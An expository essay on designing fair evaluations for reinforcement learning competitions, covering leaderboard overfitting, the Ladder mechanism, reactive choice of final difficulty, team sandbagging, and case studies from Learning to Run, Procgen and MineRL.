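A prediction contest typically returns one number per submission, but a reinforcement learning contest can return far more because an agent has to observe the environment to act in it. In the first round of Learning to Run, agents ran on the teams' own computers and exchanged messages with the organisers' environment over the internet. At each step, the team's computer received 41 numbers, including the next obstacle's distance, size and height. A full run lasted 1,000 steps and every submission ran on the same three seeds, so one submission could return up to 123,000 numbers about the test.

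A team could have used them to record the position of every obstacle, rebuild the three courses in the public simulator and train on them without limit. Kidziński and colleagues recognised this and responded with a daily quota and a separate environment for the play-off. Quotas give weaker protection here than in a prediction contest, because a single good run reveals every obstacle the agent passes. Good teams also learn more than weak ones, since an agent that falls after three metres never reaches the later obstacles.

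For the play-off, teams packed their agents into containers (self-contained software packages) and the organisers ran these on their own machines, so teams no longer received observations. Containers take more effort to prepare, and the organisers required them only from finalists, whom they expected to accept the extra work. All ten top teams from the first round accepted it.

### Fresh seeds, quotas and the Ladder

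The simplest remedy is to use new seeds for the final. Generating them in a simulator takes almost no effort, whereas a prediction contest needs new labelled data. An agent that has memorised the old courses gains no advantage on new ones, and luck in the first round doesn't carry over. But teams still keep what they have learned about the distribution in general, such as the strongest wind they are likely to face.

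Organisers can also draw new seeds for every submission in the preliminary round. Teams then gain nothing from mapping the seeds, but they can resubmit the same agent until it gets an easy draw. With fixed seeds, a deterministic agent would get the same score each time. Running more episodes helps in both cases, because four times as many episodes halve σ, the standard error of the mean score.

*How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) recommends that organisers add scenarios to the private test that entrants could not have tuned to through repeated submissions. This makes the final more demanding, but it also makes a fall in scores harder to explain, because the new scenarios may be more difficult than the old ones.

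Quotas reduce k, but they have surprisingly little effect on score inflation from luck. Cutting the limit from 25 submissions to five only lowers that inflation from 1.97σ to 1.16σ, and it deprives honest teams of most of their feedback. Quotas work better against deliberate attacks, where the gain grows with √k.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism to limit how much the leaderboard reveals, however many submissions a team makes. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. They state the rule in terms of loss, so lower is better. Let L_t be the loss of a team's t-th submission on the public cases, R_t the number on the leaderboard and η the required margin. R₀ starts at infinity, and then:

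- If L_t < R_{t−1} − η, the leaderboard shows L_t, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, R_t = R_{t−1}, and the team learns only that it has not improved enough.

Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between R_t and the true loss of the team's best submission so far. For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, this error is very likely to be at most of the order of

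(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

where n is the number of independent test cases. They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n). A leaderboard that publishes every score can have an error of the order of √(k/n), because of the voting attack.

The proof relies on the Ladder giving only limited feedback. The displayed loss can fall at most about 1/η times, each time to one of about 1/η values, which limits the number of feedback sequences a team can receive and the number of ways it can respond. Blum and Hardt can therefore apply the ordinary statistics for submissions prepared in advance to all the possible responses at once. The sampling error is roughly √(log(kn) / (ηn)), and the margin adds η. A smaller margin makes the leaderboard more precise but also makes it reveal more. The two errors are equal when η is about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), which gives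 the bound.

Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin from the data. It compares the new submission with the team's best one case by case and requires an improvement of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Under their attack, its scores were only slightly biased. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the only changes in the top ten were between nearby places. That contest had seen little overfitting, so the experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable, but it doesn't show that contests commonly need the Ladder.

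The bound is of little use in a contest with few seeds. For 100 submissions, the expression is about 0.11 with 10,000 independent cases and 0.88 with ten. Those values leave out a constant factor, and the scale runs only from 0 to 1. Longer episodes don't help, because a thousand steps on one course still count as one case. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that teams can still badly overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the test sample is small. It proposes instead publishing a bootstrapped score, computed on a random resample of the test cases.

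Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder, since each one gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams can have several accounts without meaning to cheat. In the CODS contest, each member enrolled separately, and 78 of the 149 teams listed more than one username. The Ladder also does not limit the observations an agent collects from a remote environment.

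### What happened on Kaggle

These are worst cases, and ordinary entrants may not come close to them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which determines the leaderboard, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Entrants submit predictions for both without knowing which cases belong to which. If teams had overfitted the leaderboard, their public scores would be better than their private ones.

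Roelofs and colleagues made their most detailed comparison on the 34 contests scored by accuracy. They plotted public against private accuracy for all submissions and for the top 10%, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the leaderboard. They also calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. Although some contests received tens of thousands of submissions, public and private scores agreed closely in nearly all 34. The gaps were often too large to be due to chance, especially among the top submissions, but they were typically below one percentage point.

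Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. Four had small or effectively small test sets, and the fifth had a flawed split between public and private cases. In one contest on brain recordings, the test set had about 4,000 examples, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. They also question whether limits on submissions make results more reliable.

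The reassuring result from Kaggle doesn't carry over directly to a contest with a few seeds. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 10,000 independent cases has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so the best score among 25 equally accurate submissions would overstate accuracy by less than one point. Reinforcement learning contests often use between three and a few dozen cases. The thousands of steps within an episode are not independent of each other, just as many recordings from one person are not. These contests are therefore closer to the exceptions on Kaggle than to the typical Kaggle competition.

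Unlike entrants on Kaggle, entrants with a simulator can test their agents on 10,000 seeds of their own and ignore the leaderboard, provided they know the distribution of test cases. The danger of overfitting to the leaderboard is therefore greatest when the organisers keep that distribution secret and the leaderboard is the only source of information about it.

A small test may be enough when the real differences between teams are large. On CodaLab's leaderboard for the robot arms, the top three scores are 0.9, 16.1 and 29.5. A controller that does nothing scores 100, and a reference controller with access to the true dynamics scores 1. Choosing a lucky submission is unlikely to explain gaps of that size.

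### Public and hidden scores in 2025

The CODS contest is a recent test of whether public scores predict hidden ones. Its agents answered questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a cooling machine the available sensors could detect. They all used the same language model, so this is not a reinforcement learning contest in the usual sense, but its evaluation was as small as those in many such contests. Each phase had 11 tasks, which an agent either passed or failed, so one task was worth about nine points out of 100. Teams could make up to 50 attempts.

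Patel and colleagues compared the public and hidden scores of each team's best public entry. In the planning track, where teams improved the instructions for making a plan, the average score fell from 54.0 to 42.7. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores across 20 entries was 0.69, although the paper's appendix gives 0.62. In the execution track, where teams improved the code that carried out a fixed plan, the average score fell by only 1.4 points, but the correlation across 13 entries was −0.13. One team dropped from 72.7 to 45.5, while two others rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

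The public ranking was a poor guide to hidden performance in this contest, with a correlation of −0.13 between public execution scores and hidden performance across 13 entries. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores contain no information about hidden performance, which is too strong because a sample this small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

Most of the disagreement could be luck. If an agent has a 55% chance of passing each task, its score over 11 tasks has a standard deviation of about 15 points. The best of three submissions would then score, on average, about 13 points above the agent's true pass rate, which is more than the average fall in the planning track. But luck should also have caused a clear fall in the execution track, and scores there hardly fell. Teams seem to have submitted less often in that track, which would reduce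 the effect without removing it, so the cause remains uncertain.

A change in the type of task is a less likely explanation. The paper describes the hidden tasks as coming from unseen classes of equipment, but most of those in its full list are variations on public tasks about the same machines. The planning leaderboard also gave the same score to entries that involved very different amounts of work. An entry with only cosmetic changes to the starter code tied for the highest public score with others whose instructions were several times as long. Most teams reached their best score within five submissions.

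Patel and colleagues recommend using hidden evaluation from the start, so that teams aim at the score that matters. But if teams saw those scores, the hidden tasks would leak just as the public ones did. Their suggestion to add more tasks is more promising, because with 100 tasks instead of 11, the standard deviation of the same agent's score would fall from 15 points to five.

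## Choosing the difficulty of the final after the preliminary round

Adding test cases doesn't help much if the final is so easy that every agent succeeds or so hard that every agent fails. Organisers often can't tell beforehand how good the entrants will be, so some wait for the preliminary scores before setting the difficulty of the final. This is reactive difficulty choice. The word "reactive" comes from the organisers of Learning to Run, the 2017 contest with a simulated human body, who kept the difficulty of their final secret so that they could choose it "reactively", as Kidziński and colleagues put it.

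### The task in Learning to Run

Each agent had ten simulated seconds to make the body run as far as possible past a series of obstacles. The body was simulated in OpenSim, a program that researchers use to study human movement. It had no arms and could move only in a vertical plane, with one joint at each hip, knee and ankle.

Most simulated runners have motors in their joints. This one had 18 muscles, nine in each leg, and every hundredth of a second the agent sent each muscle a number between 0 and 1. A muscle's force was

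F = F_max · (a · f_active(l) · f_velocity(v) + f_passive(l)),

where F_max is the muscle's strength, a is its activation, l is its length and v is the speed at which the length is changing. The first term is the force from activating the muscle, and the second is its passive resistance to being stretched. The same activation therefore produces different forces in different postures. Activation also lags behind the agent's command, so the agent has to start using a muscle slightly before it needs the force.

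The obstacles were soft balls fixed to the ground. Some courses also weakened the psoas, a muscle that swings the leg forward. The score for a run of length T was

score = X(T) − λ ∫₀ᵀ √L(t) dt,

where X(T) is how far the pelvis had travelled, in metres, and L(t) is the sum of the squared forces in the ligaments. The second term was meant to discourage movements that would injure a real runner. Through an early mistake, however, the organisers set λ to only 10⁻⁷. A constant ligament force of 1,000 newtons for the full ten seconds would have cost a thousandth of a point, so in practice the score was the distance. A run ended early if the pelvis dropped below 65 centimetres, which counted as a fall, but the agent kept the metres it had already covered.

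A seed, a difficulty level and a maximum number of obstacles defined each course. Entrants could vary all three on their own computers, but they didn't know the seed or the difficulty of the final.

### From the Open Stage to the Play-off

When the contest opened, Kidziński and colleagues didn't know how many people would enter or whether the task was too easy or too hard. They had already run a smaller trial contest, which showed that existing methods could make some progress on the task. They split the main contest into two rounds partly to adjust the second round's rules after watching the first.

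The first round, the Open Stage, had three fixed seeds and a qualifying score of 15 points. Kidziński and colleagues give two daily submission limits for it, one and five, and a limit of three submissions per team for the second round, the Play-off. The official rules, on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2017* page, allow five successful submissions "instead of 3" and have the organisers run the top two agents 20 times to break a tie. The 442 teams made 2,154 submissions, although one of the organisers, in Computer Vision News (2018), gave the number of participants as 471.

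The Play-off course had ten balls instead of three. Kidziński and colleagues don't say that they chose ten because of the Open Stage scores, and they may have planned it from the start. They do say that they decided on ten simulations per agent after seeing how much the scores varied in the Open Stage. That decision changed how precisely the final measured the agents, but it didn't change the task.

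The extra balls probably tested a somewhat different skill from the first three, which lay between one and five metres from the start, where a runner is still gaining speed. Each later ball lay two to four metres beyond the one before, so a good agent met most of them at full speed. Entrants had some time to prepare for this. Stelmaszczyk (2017), in *Our NIPS 2017 Learning to Run approach*, writes that once he and his partner had enough points to qualify, they trained only for the second round and its ten obstacles.

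The best score was higher on the harder course. The company NNAISENSE came fifth in the Open Stage with 42.71 metres, then won the Play-off with 45.96, further than anyone had run on the easier course. Stelmaszczyk's team also improved, from 17.51 to 18.62 metres. Since both teams had kept working on their agents, these scores don't measure how much difficulty the extra balls added.

The winner may have needed some luck. In NNAISENSE's tests, its fastest published controller fell in 8.75% of 4,000 runs. It averaged 46.01 metres when it stayed upright and 43.53 metres overall. One fall in the ten Play-off runs would have lowered its average to about 43 metres, so if this was the controller that won, it almost certainly didn't fall in the Play-off. At the fall rate measured in the tests, it would complete ten runs without falling only about 40% of the time.

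### The case for waiting

A simple model from school testing shows what organisers gain by getting the difficulty right. Suppose that an agent of skill s passes a test of difficulty d with probability

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d))).

An agent whose skill equals the difficulty passes half of its episodes. At difficulty −2, two agents with skills 1 and 2 pass 95.3% and 98.2% of episodes, a gap of 2.9 percentage points. At difficulty 6 both nearly always fail, and the gap is 1.1 points. At difficulty 1.5, halfway between their skills, the gap is 24.5 points.

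The size of the gap determines how many episodes the organisers have to run. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each agent needs about 31 episodes at difficulty 1.5, 290 at difficulty −2 and 760 at difficulty 6. Episodes were slow in Learning to Run because OpenSim is built for precision, and Stelmaszczyk reports that one could take more than a minute. At a minute each, 31 episodes take half an hour for each finalist, and 760 take more than 12 hours.

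Recent contests still turn out too easy or too hard to separate the teams. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan et al., 2026) describes a contest with two tracks, in which simulated bodies had to return table tennis balls or score penalty kicks. In the opening phase of the table tennis track, seven teams scored above 90%, which left little room to separate them. In football, only one team scored any goals. It went on to the final alone and scored in 32% of its attempts. Organisers free to adjust the final could have made the football task easier and admitted more teams, which would have produced a ranking of several methods instead of a single success.

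### How the choice can pick the winner

In the school-testing model, the more skilled agent is better at every difficulty, so the organisers' choice of difficulty can make its lead easier or harder to see but can't reverse it. If agents have different strengths, the choice of difficulty may change which one does better.

Suppose a fast runner covers 45 metres if it stays upright and 10 metres if it falls, and each obstacle has a 10% chance of making it fall. A steady runner always covers 30 metres. With n obstacles, the fast runner averages 10 + 35 × 0.9ⁿ metres.

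| Obstacles | Fast runner's average | Steady runner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.5 m | 30 m | Fast |
| 5 | 30.7 m | 30 m | Fast |
| 6 | 28.6 m | 30 m | Steady |
| 10 | 22.2 m | 30 m | Steady |

An organiser who sees a score of 35.5 in the preliminary round might reasonably decide that the course is too easy and increase the number of obstacles from three to ten. The steady runner would then win, even if the organiser had no wish to favour anyone. Neither course is the correct one unless somebody has said beforehand how many obstacles there should be. The final ranking is still good evidence of who runs further past ten obstacles, but it is weaker evidence of who runs better in general, because the organiser chose ten after seeing who was ahead with three.

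Real runners also trade speed against safety, but the leading agents fell much less often than the fast runner in this example. The company deepsense.ai, which entered Learning to Run, writes in its post *Learning to run* that its agent fell in under 8% of runs with ten random obstacles, and in under 0.5% when it moved about 20% slower. If those limits were the actual rates, the faster version would win with ten obstacles even if a fall scored nothing, since 92% of the full distance is more than 80% of it. If each obstacle carries the same risk, the slower version would overtake it only on a course with almost 30 obstacles. At the contest's spacing, a 45-metre run has room for about 16. NNAISENSE also had a controller that it labelled "robust", which ran about two metres less on average than its fast one and fell almost as often. So the step from three obstacles to ten probably did not reverse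 the order of fast and careful agents at the top of Learning to Run.

Changing the kind of difficulty can affect the results much more. In the MyoChallenge table tennis track, the opening phase used a fixed task, while the playoff varied the incoming balls. CIAO Group came second in the opening phase with 96%, then scored 1% in the playoff. The winner, ActingAI, fell only from 100% to 64%. If the organisers had chosen between a fixed and a varied final after seeing these agents, their choice would also have determined whether CIAO Group finished near the top or near the bottom.

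Organisers also have far less opportunity to pick a winner if they adjust the difficulty before the serious entries arrive than if they do it when the final agents are already in. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* reports that the organisers of the 2020 contest on running electricity grids adjusted the difficulty during a warm-up phase and then fixed the evaluation environment. Teams still had the whole feedback phase in which to adapt, and the organisers could hardly have guessed which agents the adjustment would favour. The leading teams kept the same order from the feedback phase to the test phase, apart from one that had overfitted and lost ten points. The order held mainly because both phases drew their cases from the same distribution, so it doesn't show that the earlier adjustment was neutral.

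### Sandbagging

If strong preliminary scores lead to a harder final, a team that would do badly on a harder course has a reason to score below its ability in the preliminary round. This tactic, called sandbagging, can help the team even when the organisers follow a sensible rule.

If the difficulty of the final depends on preliminary scores, a team can gain by hiding its best agent. Suppose a fast agent runs 35.5 metres on a course with three obstacles and 22.2 metres on one with ten, while a steady agent runs 30 metres on either. The preliminary round has three obstacles, and the final will have ten if the best preliminary score is above 33 metres and three otherwise. If the fast team enters its real agent in the preliminary round, the final has ten obstacles and the team loses by 22.2 to 30. If it enters a deliberately slow agent that scores 25, the best preliminary score is 30, so the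 final keeps three obstacles and the team wins with its real agent by 35.5 to 30.

The steady team can't stop this honestly, because its agent never runs further than 30 metres. It could cheat by inflating its own score, memorising the preliminary courses if they never change, as in the Open Stage of Learning to Run. Under a reactive rule, the inflated score could lead the organisers to set a harder final, which would suit the team better. Overfitting the leaderboard is normally useless once the final uses new seeds, but here it would still affect the final's difficulty.

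A large field is the most important of several conditions that make sandbagging less attractive. If the rule depends on the best preliminary score, one strong team that submits its best agent is enough to trigger the harder final. Suppose nine other teams have agents that can pass the threshold, and each independently has a 30% chance of submitting its best one. The chance that all nine hold back is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. A team that sandbags in that field gives up its place on the leaderboard and usually faces the harder final anyway.

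Prizes for the preliminary round and a demanding qualifying rule also discourage sandbagging. Stelmaszczyk writes that the organisers of Learning to Run originally planned to admit the top ten teams to the Play-off but later switched to admitting every team with at least 15 points. This helped teams that had been unlucky on the three seeds, but it also made sandbagging safer, because a team whose agent could run 40 metres could hide most of its speed and still qualify easily. Under the top-ten rule, it would have had to stay close to its real level.

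A team that deliberately submits a weak agent also loses feedback on its best one. That loss matters a lot when the leaderboard is the only guide to the hidden conditions, but it mattered little in Learning to Run, where teams could test on as many courses of their own as their computing time allowed. Uncertainty was probably a better deterrent there. Entrants didn't know how the organisers would translate scores into difficulty, so they couldn't calculate how much a weak score would help them, though they could still guess that it would make the final easier.

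Kidziński and colleagues report no sandbagging, but it would be difficult to detect, because teams also hide their strength for other reasons and honest teams can improve late. In the power-grid contest, the organisers offered prizes to teams that made their entries public partway through, but the leading teams stayed out because they "did not want to reveal their best agent", presumably for fear that rivals would copy it. The winners, from the Chinese company Baidu, gained about ten points from a new training method that they added in the last ten days. Organisers who had set the difficulty from earlier scores would have underestimated them, and could not have told from the scores alone whether Baidu had been holding the method back.

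### Possible remedies

Before the contest, organisers can publish a rule that turns preliminary scores into a difficulty level. For instance, they might set the number of obstacles in the final to the number at which the median qualifier falls in half its runs. This stops them from choosing a course that suits a favourite, whether deliberately or not. However, a team willing to underperform on purpose then knows exactly which threshold to aim for. Using the median instead of the best score reduces this problem, since one team can barely move the median of a large field. The rule can also depend on the organisers' own baseline or on an earlier trial contest, so that entrants can't change the difficulty by holding back in the preliminary round. The organisers then lose some of the benefit of waiting for the preliminary results, because a baseline may be a poor guide to what the best teams can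 do.

The organizers can also give the decision to someone who sees the scores without the teams' names. This protects against favouritism but not against sandbagging or accidental winner-picking. A person who knows only that an anonymous agent ran 35.5 metres can still decide that the course is too easy, add seven balls and make the steady runner win. Hiding the names may not even work when there is a public leaderboard, because anyone can look up who scored 35.5. Showing this person only a summary of the whole field, such as the median and the spread, would be safer.

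The organisers can also run the final at several difficulty levels and publish all the results. In the example, they could test both runners with three, six and ten obstacles. The fast runner would average 28.8 metres and the steady runner 30, so the steady runner would win. With one, three and ten obstacles, the fast runner would average 33.1 metres and win. Because the choice of levels can decide who gets the prize, the organisers should announce the levels and their weights in advance. The separate results are still more informative than a single ranking, because they show that one agent is better on clear ground and the other on cluttered ground.

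Testing at several difficulty levels takes more computing time because each level needs a full set of runs. With ten obstacles, the fast runner's score varies so much between runs that an average over ten runs has a standard error of about 5.3 metres. If the organisers divided ten runs among three levels, the standard error with ten obstacles would rise to almost ten metres, which is more than the 7.8-metre gap between the two agents.

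Reporting several levels is probably the best of these remedies, because it is the only one that lets outsiders check whether the difficulty affected the ranking. The power-grid contest did something similar within a single final. Its 24 test weeks included some that every agent handled equally well and some that only one or two agents got through. In one of the two tracks, there were nine weeks that no agent got through. Mixing difficulties this way wastes some episodes, but the organisers don't have to guess a single correct difficulty, and teams have little reason to try to manipulate the choice.

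### Planned harder rounds and changed rules

Organisers can make a final harder than the preliminary round without basing its difficulty on the preliminary results. The MyoChallenge organisers designed an easy opening phase to encourage beginners and a varied playoff to test robustness. Unity introduced a new version of its tower for the second round of its contest (*Obstacle Tower Challenge Round 2 begins today*). *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) reports that the organisers of a contest in the game world Neural MMO used stronger baselines from round to round. If organisers fix the harder round before the first submission arrives, scores can't influence it and sandbagging is pointless. Outsiders can only be sure of this if the organisers publish the plan, or at least a dated description of it, in advance. The published account of Learning to Run shows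 that the organisers had arranged to be able to react to the preliminary results, but not whether they did.

Organizers can leave the difficulty of the final open if the rules allow for it from the start. Changing a rule during the contest, such as the number of permitted submissions or the scoring formula, breaks a promise that entrants have already relied on. This is true even if the change is an improvement, since teams may have spent weeks preparing for the old version.

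Organisers usually change rules because something has gone wrong. In the first AI Driving Olympics, a self-driving contest, an agent got a high score for distance by spinning in a circle, because the formula initially counted speed and ignored progress along the lane. *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023) reviews the event and concludes that the rules changed "too frequently and too close to the end of the competition". Learning to Run, by contrast, kept its mistaken value of λ, so agents could strain their ligaments with almost no penalty. This made the contest less realistic, but every team could optimise the same score.

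Organisers sometimes have to change a contest because they lose resources. The 2023 Neural MMO contest lost 90% of its promised computing power and technical support after six months of preparation. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an apology from one of the organisers, who had to rewrite the evaluation while the contest was running and effectively drop one of its tracks. To compensate entrants, they manually evaluated the agents that had failed in the automatic system.

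### The Procgen dispute

The 2020 Procgen contest, on computer-generated video games, shows how a series of small changes can affect what a final measures. Its two goals were sample efficiency, or how well an agent plays after limited practice, and generalisation, or how well it plays new levels after training on only 200 levels of each game.

Under AIcrowd's published rules, the second round would cover both sample efficiency and generalisation, and its leaderboard would use four public games and one private one. The top ten entries would then be evaluated more thoroughly on 16 public and four private games. When the round opened, however, the leaderboard used six public and four private games. In the forum thread *Round 2 is open for submissions*, an organiser told entrants that training during the round would use unlimited levels and that the generalisation test would come towards the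 end. The leaderboard therefore gave them feedback only on sample efficiency.

Saving computing power seems to have been one reason for the arrangement. In another thread, *number of environments in round 2*, one entrant argued that if the organisers wanted to do this, they should cut the number of daily submissions instead of changing the schedule. Another disagreed because people without large computers of their own needed those submissions to test their ideas.

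Near the end, an entrant called the_raven_chaser complained in *Is it a preknowledge that we should select one of existing submissions* of having only just learned that finalists had to choose from the agents they had already submitted. The entrant had expected to submit a new agent for the generalisation test. While working on sample efficiency, the entrant had left data augmentation and batch normalisation out of all the earlier submissions, but would have wanted them for generalisation.

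An organiser replied that the published rules listed only three rounds in which teams could submit, and that the final evaluation was meant to check that results were consistent. Asking teams at all was a concession, since the organisers would normally have taken the best entries from the leaderboard. The entrant accepted some of the blame but pointed out that the organisers had also departed from the published rules. They had changed the number of games on the leaderboard and cut the number of submissions each team could pick from three to one.

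The organiser was right about what the rules said, but the entrant's complaint about the test was reasonable, because a team that followed the leaderboard was improving its agent for a different goal from the one that half of the final would measure. The generalisation ranking therefore partly reflects how well agents built for sample efficiency happened to generalise. It probably understates what some teams could have done with feedback on the right task.

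*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that finalists could eventually name a separate submission for each goal, which met part of the complaint. It also states that the second round limited training to 200 levels, which contradicts what the organiser told entrants at the time. The published rules gave the four private games half of the total weight, but in the final all 20 games counted equally. The private games therefore made up only a fifth of the score, which reduced the disadvantage for teams that had tuned their methods to the public games.

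The rules had also promised to average each agent's score over three training runs, but the organisers used the highest of the three, which favours methods whose results vary more between runs. For example, if one method averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and another averages 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of three runs would be about 0.51 for the first and 0.52 for the second. The competition's winner led both tracks by enough that this is unlikely to have decided first place, but the teams in second and third place for generalisation were only about 0.01 apart.

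## Submitting the training code instead of the trained agent

The Procgen organisers could train each agent three times because teams had submitted their training code. In most contests, organisers receive only the finished agent and can't see how a team made it. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, the report on a 2020 contest set in the video game Minecraft, lists what this can hide. A team may have written parts of the agent's behaviour by hand, used far more computing power than its rivals, or tried many settings and seeds until one run went well. In each case the agent's score is real, but it is poor evidence that the learning method would work for anyone else.

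Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*, propose scoring the learning procedure. An ordinary final round estimates J(π) for a policy π that the team has chosen. Under their proposal, the organisers run the team's training program A from scratch in an environment e′ that the team has never seen, with new random choices ω′, and estimate J(A(e′, ω′)). They and their fellow organisers tried this in the MineRL contests of 2019 and 2020.

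### The diamond task

In both years the task was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. The agent started with nothing, at a random place in a randomly generated world. It received a 64 × 64 pixel image and a list of the items it carried. It acted 20 times a second and had 15 minutes, or 18,000 frames. An agent must obtain a long chain of other items before it can get a diamond, so the organisers also rewarded the first time it obtained each of them.

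| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Stone pickaxe and furnace | 32 each | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The final score was an average over 100 episodes in 2019 and 200 in 2020. An average of 60 is hard to interpret by itself, because it could come from an agent that makes stone tools in most episodes or from one that usually fails but makes an iron pickaxe in one episode out of nine.

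The organisers supplied 60 million frames of human play to help the agents learn. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021), who entered in 2020 as HelloWorld, report in *SEIHAI* that only 211 of the recordings came from the diamond task. Most of the others showed simpler tasks, such as chopping trees.

### Retraining and changed worlds

In the first round of the 2019 MineRL contest, teams submitted trained agents and saw their scores. The 13 teams with the best rule-compliant agents reached the final, where each could submit up to five training programs. The organisers trained each program from random weights for six days and ranked teams by their best result. To stop teams from submitting networks already trained on the task, they deleted every file larger than 4 megabytes and blocked the programs' internet access (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition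 on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

These quotas changed several times. The contest proposal by Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, would have given 20 finalists two retrainings each before a final run. The rules entrants accepted, which one of them copied into the forum thread *Competition rules*, allowed ten finalists, four retrainings of four days each, and 20 submissions in the first round. The submission limit later rose to 25 because of a bug. Some agents had used a loop in old versions of the software to collect rewards that should have been impossible. In its *Announcement*, AIcrowd told teams to retrain without the loop and gave them five extra submissions.

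The organisers also changed the game for the final. In 2019 they used surface textures that no team had seen and altered the action space. In 2020 they remapped the textures, randomised the effects of actions and changed the game's dynamics. The human demonstrations had to match the changed game, since an agent can't easily learn from recordings of a world that looks different from its own. The organisers had stored the recordings as the messages between a player's computer and the game server, so they could replay them with any textures.

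The helicopter event tested how a finished agent coped with new wind, whereas in MineRL the submitted code trained an agent for days in the world with changed textures before the organisers scored it there. Only the code had to carry over to the new textures. Submitting code therefore guards against environment overfitting, but a good score doesn't show that the resulting agent would cope if the textures changed again.

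### Obfuscated actions and fixed budgets

Hand-written rules work as well after retraining as before, so in 2020 the organisers tried to make them impossible to write by hiding what the actions and observations meant.

They used an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder g turns its input into a list of numbers and a decoder f turns the list back. An action such as crafting planks became a list of 64 numbers between about −1 and 1, with no label. The agent had to output such a list, and the decoder translated it into a move in the game. The agent's inventory, meaning the items it carried, also reached it as 64 unlabelled numbers. The organisers trained the two networks to minimise

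L = E[d(f(g(y)), y) + H(g(y))] + E[H′(f(z))],

where y is a random original action and z is a random point in the 64-dimensional box. The first term, d, measures how much an action changes when the networks encode and decode it. H is a penalty for codes that fall outside the box, and H′ is a penalty for points in the box that decode to something that isn't a valid action. When the loss is close to zero, every action has a code and practically every code produces a legal action. The organisers trained the networks until the error was at most 10⁻¹². They chose 64 dimensions because that was enough to hold all the actions but few enough for algorithms to learn within the time limit.

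For the final, the organisers re-encoded the actions, so a team that had worked out which 64 numbers meant "craft planks" would have gained nothing by hard-coding them. They left the images unchanged because they also wanted to encourage research on learning from pixels.

The last restriction was a fixed training budget, which in 2020 was 8 million frames of practice and four days on one NVIDIA P100 graphics processor. Eight million frames are about 111 hours of play, or 444 full-length episodes. Guss and colleagues cite more than 11,000 years of play for OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2. Skipped frames counted toward the limit, so a program couldn't get more practice by repeating an action without looking at the frames in between.

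The computing limit applied to a single training run, but teams could use as much computing power as they liked while developing the program. A team with a hundred machines could run the four-day training a hundred times with different settings and submit the settings that worked best. This matters in Minecraft because the simulator is slow. In *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report that it runs at no more than 300 steps a second, so extensive tuning takes a lot of computing power. The limit therefore ensures that other researchers can afford to repeat the winning run, but richer teams still have an advantage.

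### How the 2019 entrants got round the rules

The 2019 rules banned hand-written policies and switching between learned policies on a hand-written condition, such as whether the agent was carrying a certain item. But they left entrants considerable freedom to redesign the actions. The top nine teams all reduced the action space, for instance by removing actions that human experts almost never took. Some also built small sub-policies by hand, using their knowledge of Minecraft. Mao and colleagues describe the leading 2019 methods as full of hand-crafted rules and "meta-actions", which bundle several moves into one.

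The organisers found this hard to police. They could enforce limits on frames and training time automatically, but a committee had to read the code to look for hidden rules, which took more hours than expected. The 2020 competition rules stated explicitly what teams could not do. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* give the example of an added action that breaks a log and then places a crafting table.

Houghton and colleagues write that retraining in a changed world "guarantees" reproducible and robust submissions. Someone other than the team has produced the agent at least once, which is not true of most published results. However, ranking teams by the best of up to five trainings favours luck, as does a leaderboard that shows each team's best submission. Luck in training can be considerable. The team that came fifth in 2019 trained a network to imitate human players, and in *Playing Minecraft with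 Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) report that its performance varied significantly depending on when they stopped training. The score of a single retrained agent doesn't show how much the next run would differ.

### The 2020 results

In 2020, 36 teams scored above zero in the first round, but only seven did so in the final.

| Team | First round | Final |
|---|---|---|
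| cit-ec.de | 6.40 (5th) | 72.51 (1st) |
| HelloWorld | 19.84 (1st) | 39.55 (2nd) |
| michal_opanowicz | 9.29 (3rd) | 13.29 (3rd) |
| NoActionWasted | 16.48 (2nd) | 12.79 (4th) |
| Rabbits | not in the top nine | 5.16 (5th) |
| MajiManji | not in the top nine | 2.49 (6th) |
| BeepBoop | 3.11 (12th) | 1.97 (7th) |

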